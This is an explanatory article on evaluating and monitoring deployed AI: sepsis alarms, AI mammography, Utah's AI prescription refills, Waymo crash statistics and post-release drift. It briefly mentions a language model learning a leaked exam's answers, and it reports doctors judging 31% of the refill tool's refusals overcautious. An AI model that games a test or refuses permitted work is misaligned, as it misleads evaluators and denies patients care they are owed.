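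The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable and may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, so they could not describe how they actually felt. But a higher exam score would be poor evidence that the problem has gone away, because the older models had already named the right conditions nearly every time. Checking whether it has gone away requires repeating the test with human participants.

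### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model that uses those records to predict which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had properly checked it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The researchers evaluated the model's scores using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and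 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged patients in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Based on the published counts, about 12% of its flags were correct, and its overall accuracy was roughly 80%, compared with 93% for flagging nobody.

The result looks even worse when the model is compared with doctors, who were already treating many of the patients it identified. It picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

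One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two analyses differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may suspect an infection, so the model could gain accuracy by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one.

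A model's performance at one hospital is a poor guide to its performance at another. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the original sepsis model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

### What has changed since

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

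| Health system | AUC | Score needed for a flag | Specificity | Sepsis base rate | Share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its flags were correct. But most of the new version's flags were still wrong. MetroHealth had the highest specificity but a lower share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer at Emory's threshold of 37.

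The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%.

According to Epic's figures for August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

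### Running in silence

Wong and colleagues collected their data after the hospitals had switched on the new alerts. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which would help it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, avoids the problem.

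Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area and beyond. They first trained the model on local records. Then, from March to August 2024, it produced a score every 15 minutes during 198,494 visits, without showing the scores to clinicians. The researchers compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis: one common in research, one used to judge hospital quality and one meant for public health surveillance.

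The model's AUC was 0.89 under the research definition, which found 5,832 cases, 0.94 under the quality definition, which found 2,366, and 0.85 under the surveillance definition, which found 3,881. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these AUCs. The model's flags were most reliable under the research definition, partly because it found the most cases, even though the AUC was highest under the quality definition.

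Easy cases also raised the model's overall AUC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients the hospital admitted from the emergency department. The second figure is more relevant to a doctor on a ward.

The researchers also reported results by patient group, again under the research definition. The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients, so the model was no worse at ranking Black and Asian patients than white patients. For patients of several or other races, the AUC was based on only 36 cases, too few to support much of a conclusion.

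### A randomised trial of mammography

Silent running cannot show whether patients do better when doctors see the AI's output. That takes a trial that changes care for some patients but not others. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in January 2026, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, the standard practice. In the other group, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

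A human therefore read every scan, the arrangement 81% of Americans chose in the Quinnipiac poll. The trial did not test AI reading scans alone.

The earlier results were encouraging, with 29% more cancers detected and 44% less screen-reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But detecting more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed.

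*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to test whether AI screening was no more than 20% worse, and it passed, since 1.18 is below 1.20. It did not show that AI screening was better, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts" them by 12%, therefore goes too far.

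Sensitivity rose clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. However, the trial calculated sensitivity from the cancers that screening found and those that appeared afterwards (interval cancers), so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. The published rates imply that AI screening found about 75 more cancers than standard screening but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so may be dangerous cancers caught unusually early, and some may never have caused harm. Interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive or large, which favours the first possibility, but the researchers present those comparisons as descriptive only.

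Although these questions remain unsettled, I would put more weight on MASAI than on any of the sepsis studies. It compared radiologists working with AI against the screening women would otherwise have had. The radiologists using AI did no worse on the trial's main measure, with far less reading. A health service where only one radiologist reads each scan would need its own comparison.

### What US regulators ask for

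The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not generally require a trial like MASAI. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This can require performance data, but it seldom requires evidence that patients end up healthier. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker has to show safety and effectiveness directly. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a device, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

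Reviews of the FDA's public summaries have found thin evidence of how well medical AI devices work across hospitals and patient groups. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only tests on past data. For 93, they reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned considering performance by demographic group. Muralidharan and colleagues looked at 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024). Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% left out their ages.

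The FDA may have seen data that the summaries omit, so these figures are a better measure of what outsiders can learn than of how much testing the makers did. But a hospital choosing a product is also an outsider, and if its patients are mostly old or mostly Black, it usually cannot tell from the summary whether the device was tested on people like them.

### Licensing software the way we license doctors

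Device rules suit a product with one fixed purpose. A language model can take a history, suggest a diagnosis and recommend a drug, which looks more like practising medicine. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues ask in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) whether it is time to license AI. Doctors pass exams, then treat patients under supervision, and only later work independently, within a specialty and under a board that can revoke their licence. AI could earn its independence in similar steps.

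The comparison between doctors and AI has limits. Examiners don't test whether a young doctor can read a label or remember what the patient said a minute ago, because one who passes a hard exam almost certainly can. Software can pass the exam and still fail at these tasks. Its faults are also present in every copy, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients. Finally, an update can change the software after it has qualified.

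Utah has gone furthest in trying something like this, though it says it does not license AI companies to practise. A 2024 law lets a state office waive rules for a company while it tests a product. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's software can renew existing prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

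In Doctronic's Utah pilot of AI prescription refills, a doctor licensed in the state reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. Then they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

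The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but gives no required figure. The office's current *Frequently Asked Questions* say that a tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before doctors stop approving each decision in advance. A published number would let outsiders judge whether the tool had performed well enough to move beyond that stage.

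The original 250 cases were also too few for 192 drugs. They averaged about 1.3 per drug, so the software could have begun sending renewals of a drug straight to pharmacies before any doctor had checked its work on that drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications and has removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Even so, a few hundred cases cannot rule out rare but serious errors.

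### What the first months in Utah showed

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure to 97%, but that gives the software two chances to pass. The doctors thought 31% of its decisions not to renew were overly cautious. One of the founders said the company could tune it to approve more. That would help patients for whom the software is too cautious, but it could also let through more renewals that a doctor should have stopped, which is the worse error.

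The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged the cases from information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, the doctors might not have known to worry about it. The state has begun an independent review, which could help if the reviewers speak directly to some of the patients.

The evaluation also did not compare the software with ordinary renewals. Doctronic's proposal says that doctors often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. If so, the software might check renewals more carefully than the process it would replace, but 91% agreement with a reviewing doctor cannot show whether it does. To find out, the same reviewers could assess the software's renewals alongside a sample of ordinary ones from local clinics, without knowing which were which.

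Doctors have objected to the pilot itself. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot, pointing out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer only for the first phase. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, called the pilot a measured step.

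The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. It also reports that Utah waived its rules and that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that one approval quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone intended. Utah has since authorised another company's software for the harder task of diagnosing mild acne and treating it with approved creams. Doctronic's results, however good, would not be evidence for this use, because diagnosis is a different task.

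### The cost of waiting

Doctronic replies to its critics that delay also kills people. It argues that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke (quoted in Medical Economics, 2026). Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription.

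The principle is right. Leaving things as they are is also a decision, and regulators seldom get the blame for people who die waiting for something better. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment with a 4% rise in mortality, so patients would probably die if a hospital held back a good sepsis alarm for years.

Pavelle's numbers do not show how many lives his product would save, though. His 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals would not help them much. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of it were due in later phases.

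Skipping the tests does not guarantee an early benefit. Hospitals that adopted Epic's first model without checking it got an alarm that, at Michigan, missed two cases in three. Some tests are also quick. Mass General Brigham's silent run took less than six months and exposed no patient to a bad alert, while MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its final results. A hospital could reasonably require a silent run for every tool and reserve trials like MASAI for tools that would change the care of thousands of people. Utah could test whether quicker renewals prevent harm by offering them first to a random half of applicants, then comparing missed doses and hospital visits between the two groups.

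## How much evidence is enough: the case of driverless cars

A few hundred prescriptions could not rule out rare but serious errors in Utah, and such errors are even harder to rule out for driverless cars. About one person dies on American roads for every 92 million miles of driving, so driverless cars twice as deadly as human drivers would probably cover their first 20 million miles without killing anyone. Testers therefore need either an enormous number of miles or some other kind of evidence. Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, now has enough miles to answer some questions about safety, but not yet to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

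### The zero-failure bound

The least demanding case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system fails with probability r on each trial, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, the tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate r would manage it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

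(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − r) is very close to −r when r is small, gives

n ≥ −ln(1 − C)/r

For 95% confidence that the error rate is below r, the tester needs about 3/r trials without an error, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6/r. Even an error-free result in Utah's first 250 renewals would rule out only an error rate above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a serious error rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 renewals without a serious error.

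Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), treated each mile a driverless car travels as a trial. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

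Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far more driving. If they are 20% safer, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect 124 deaths at the human rate and 99 at the cars' rate. A count of 99 typically varies by chance by about its square root, or 10, so the gap of 25 is about two and a half times the chance variation, which is just enough for this test. If the cars are only 5% safer, the gap over the same distance shrinks but the chance variation hardly changes, so the test needs 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

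Even these figures are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the death rate for human drivers were fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that Kalra and Paddock claimed only that road testing would not be enough, though some people took their work to mean that nobody could ever test a driverless car. It also notes that a car ten times better than human drivers could be shown to be better much sooner than one that was slightly better.

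### What happens when the software changes

The formula assumes that r is the same on every mile. A software update can change r, so strictly, the count of miles restarts at zero with each release. The same applies when the company moves to a new city or fits its system to a different car. If engineers can show that an update affects only, say, how the car chooses a parking space, most of the old miles remain relevant. They need evidence for this because a small change in code can have large effects.

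A clean record also justifies more confidence when there were already good reasons to expect one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post about Kalra and Paddock's work, a safety researcher argues that nobody develops a car without abundant precautions, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Suppose a new car is either ten times safer than a human driver or twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who started at even odds should still give the deadly version an 11% chance. Someone who started 90% sure of the safe version should give the deadly one about 1.4%. Miles driven before an update can contribute to that starting confidence, even if they no longer count as trials of the new version.

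### Evidence other than deaths

Researchers can learn faster by counting injuries instead of deaths. Americans reported about 70 injuries for every road death in 2013, so Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles fall to 161 million for a test based on injuries. But to draw a conclusion about deaths, researchers must assume that a car that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. That might not hold for a car that handles slow traffic perfectly but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry when driving fast.

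Simulation allows driving software to be tested cheaply over many miles, including in situations too dangerous to stage. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tested the planning software of a system called Autoware Universe in about 6,000 runs. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate that the researchers used for comparison. The reliability of this figure depends on how realistic the simulated traffic was. The researchers also gave the software correct information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the test excluded crashes caused by the car failing to detect something.

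Waymo has simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids fatal human mistakes, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because every crash in the set began with a human mistake.

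In scenario tests, examiners set up particular situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car, and check how the driverless car responds. They can repeat the tests after every update. But a pass is reassuring only if the tests cover the situations that will kill people. Developers who know the scenarios can also tune the car to them, much as a language model can learn the answers to a leaked exam.

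A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix. The developer divides this into claims about separate hazards, such as a failed sensor or a cyclist at night. It then sets a standard for each claim and attaches the test results meant to meet it. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and later checks that decision against crash statistics.

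A safety case can include knowledge of how the car works, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. But it relies on the assumptions that the developer has thought of every important hazard and that passing the tests for each one makes the car safe. If the developer misses a hazard, no failed test will reveal it.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compared its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The intervals below are approximations based on the published rates and mileage. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human rate.

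| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The biggest improvement was at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was smaller for front-to-rear collisions. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, almost half of all its injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

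The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on how Waymo built its benchmark. It used police records and official mileage for ordinary cars, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two cars hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it was.

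Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. That estimate is national and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo did not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage on those measures look smaller than it is.

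Differences in the human benchmark also explain most of the variation between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49.

### An outside check, and the criticisms

Waymo employees designed the method and ran the comparison, but peer-reviewed journals have published it and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the overall rates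 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because the sample has only 64 Waymo crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the overall reduction between roughly 60% and 76%.

The IIHS researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police to get that sample. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers kept 22% of 736 crashes across all companies, and a stricter or looser standard would have changed the result.

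In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, compared with Waymo's 90%. The two figures measure different things, since IIHS counted all crashes serious enough to report and Waymo's figure covers only those with injuries. Some of the gap may also come from Waymo's adjustment for the districts it serves, which would overstate Waymo's reduction if it exaggerates how often people crash there.

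Other criticisms concern what the record covers. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the mileage data are too coarse to adjust for time of day. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. The figures are therefore an average of past versions, weighted towards recent ones, rather than a measure of the version on the road today or the new Hyundai model Waymo has begun to test.

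The comparison with all human drivers includes people in old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims for Waymo's driverless cars over 25 million miles with those for recent models driven by people, and still found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

The evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries is strong, but Waymo's publicity goes beyond it. In September the company called the data "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The 841 is the difference between an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had and Waymo's count of its own. It is a central estimate, and chance alone could put the true figure about 30 lower.

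None of this applies to Waymo's rivals, which have to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. That can show whether a fleet has an unusually large share of, say, junction crashes, but not whether it crashes more often overall, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix.

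### Deaths

Waymo's mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example. But that figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The example also uses a national death rate that includes motorcycles, lorries and freeway driving, so it is a poor match for taxis on city streets.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and reports them only within the category of serious injury or worse. Its published rates imply about three crashes in that category, compared with 58 for human drivers. At the national rate, the same distance would produce about three deaths. Waymo has done better than that unless nearly all of its serious crashes were fatal, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be luck. The count of serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo lists a crash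 as "unknown" on this measure until it obtains the police report.

The best guess is still that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because they have had so few serious crashes and software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. But they haven't driven enough miles to prove it. Waymo added about 50 million miles between April and June. At that pace, it would take more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to confirm a 20% improvement, though a much larger improvement could be confirmed far sooner.

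### Britain's careful and competent driver

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted. Britain has chosen a stricter standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must publish safety principles and consider them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall.

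Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. If removing drunk drivers cut the death rate by that much, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a fatality would rise from 275 million miles to about 465 million. The increase would be smaller if some of those crashes would have happened even with sober drivers.

The UK government published ten draft principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, interact safely with vulnerable road users, and stay within the conditions they were designed for. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so a rise in injuries among cyclists would not be acceptable just because total injuries fell. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's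 *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

The draft contains no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government argues that British trials will be too small to test such a target for some years, that local collision records are unreliable, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform a decision made before release. These are good reasons, but the government also assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. An examiner can watch a car give way correctly a hundred times and learn almost nothing about a fault that appears once in a million junctions. A human learner who passes the test also has ordinary eyesight and common sense, which nobody needs to examine separately.

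Two further safeguards may help. A proposed United Nations regulation would require manufacturers to supply a safety case, and is expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it. The Act also requires the transport secretary to report every year on how well authorised vehicles perform.

### How safe people want the cars to be

The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, asked whether a driverless car should match a careful and competent driver, match a driver who never causes an accident, or be safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When a later consultation proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. People who answer consultations are not representative of the public, and many have a commercial interest.

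The Department for Transport also commissioned six public workshops. Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found its wording ambiguous and talked about behaviour rather than crash rates. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

A survey by DG Cities, a research company, found that promising a higher standard than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. Telling people about the cars' safety features also worked better than the industry's usual argument, which is that humans often make mistakes. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that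 people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. But demanding more of a machine can be reasonable, because drivers accept the risk of their own mistakes, while pedestrians have no say in the risk of a company's mistakes.

None of these studies produced a figure for the death rate people would accept, and the amount of testing needed depends on that figure. If people insisted on a fifth of the present rate, the distance cars would have to drive without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 1.4 billion.

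Experience might make people less demanding, and some participants in the British focus groups wanted to see wide use first. Gallup found fewer Americans thinking that AI drives worse than people over the same years that robotaxis spread, but other kinds of AI spread too, so we can't attribute the change to the cars. Ridership doesn't show the effect of experience either, because the more than 100,000 people Waymo carried in Houston before opening to everyone came from a list of people who had already expressed interest.

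A better test would survey the same residents before and after a service opens, and compare them with people in a similar city without one. Lewis (2026) reports in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that public rides began there in September with drivers still on board, so researchers could begin such a test by surveying Londoners before the drivers leave.

### Releasing early or waiting

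In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra and her colleague David Groves argue for releasing driverless cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers. They modelled different release dates and found that this could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years compared with waiting until the cars are nearly perfect. A small improvement prevents many deaths over trillions of miles, and the cars get better as they drive. Waiting would save as many lives only if developers could improve the cars quickly without putting many on the road, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

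Kalra's own earlier work raises the main difficulty with this argument. The model assumes a car known to be slightly better than a human driver, but confirming a 20% improvement would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator who approves a car because it seems 10% safer may be approving one that is 10% more dangerous. Every car in the fleet would share the fault, and a run of deaths could turn the public against safer cars that came later. The people most exposed might also be pedestrians who never chose to take part.

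Both arguments allow for starting small. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a year and is twice as deadly as human drivers would cause, on average, about one extra death every nine years. If it took over all American driving at the same death rate, it would cause more than 30,000 extra deaths a year. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot schemes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. A company could begin with a few cars and a convincing safety case, then expand in steps, each justified by its record on less serious crashes.

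Waymo's injury figures are good enough that making it wait to expand until it can prove its cars reduce deaths would probably lead to more deaths. A new company that doesn't publish its mileage has given regulators no comparable reason to let it expand.

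## Keeping control after release: updates, monitoring and human reviewers

Waymo keeps counting crashes after it puts its cars on the road because a test result describes one version of a system, used by particular people in particular conditions, and any of these can change after release. If the system gets worse, someone has to notice and have the power to stop it. Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to do this, but in experiments reviewers have often followed a system's bad advice.

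### Why test results expire

The people a system serves can change. If sepsis becomes rarer on a ward, a larger share of a sepsis alarm's flags will be wrong even though the software works as before. People also adapt their behaviour to the system. Applicants who learn that software screens their CVs may start writing for it, so phrases that used to indicate experience may stop doing so.

Providers also update their products. Researchers have often studied how useful AI is in mammography, but according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, they have not examined in depth how results change between versions. Sometimes the provider doesn't control the change. A hiring tool may run on another company's general-purpose language model, which that company can alter or withdraw. In Gao and colleagues' hiring tests, GPT-3.5 favoured white names while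 most later models favoured Black ones, so a bias audit of a tool running on the old model would be weak evidence about the same tool on a new one.

A breast-screening tool called Mia went wrong without any update to Mia itself. Researchers ran it on 55,916 past screens from north-east Scotland, taken between 2016 and 2019, so its output didn't affect anyone's care. At the maker's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5% the screening service had recalled. The maker then set a threshold for the site. But the researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the X-ray machines at different times, each time after an upgrade to the machine's own software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% afterwards, while the radiologists reading the same images performed about as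 well as before.

Using separate thresholds for images taken before and after the upgrade lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13%. If a hospital had tested Mia a week before the upgrade, the result would have been valid at the time but not after the upgrade.

### Monitoring, step by step

The staff who use a system are badly placed to notice such a change. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that clinicians using Epic's first sepsis model saw alerts one patient at a time and could not judge how the model performed across a population. To detect a change in performance, someone has to collect the cases and count them.

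Counting requires a log. For each case, it should record the input, the output, the threshold, the date, the version of the software and of any underlying model, and what the human reviewer did. The Scottish researchers could explain the jump in recalls only because each image file recorded which software the X-ray machine was running.

The next step is to find out whether the system was right. A biopsy can confirm this within weeks, but an interval cancer may take two years to appear, and an employer may need a year to judge a new worker. In the meantime, the organisation can watch quicker signals, such as the share of people flagged and how often reviewers override the system. These show that something has changed but not whether the system has got worse, since a rise in flags may mean more people are ill.

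The organisation should set the alarm's limits beforehand. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month and its tool normally recalls 11% of them. The standard error is √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point. With limits three standard errors above and below 11%, the alarm would sound below 8% or above 14%, so a jump like the Scottish one would set it off in the first month. If nothing has changed, each check has about a one in 370 chance of a false alarm. A clinic that checks 20 groups of patients every month would get about two false alarms every three years. With limits of two standard errors, it would get about 11 false alarms a year, and staff might start ignoring them.

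A loss of accuracy takes longer to detect, especially in small groups. A clinic needs data on about 70 cancers to have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. The Scottish service found 450 cancers in three years, so it would need about six months to find that many, or nearly five years in a group that made up a tenth of the patients.

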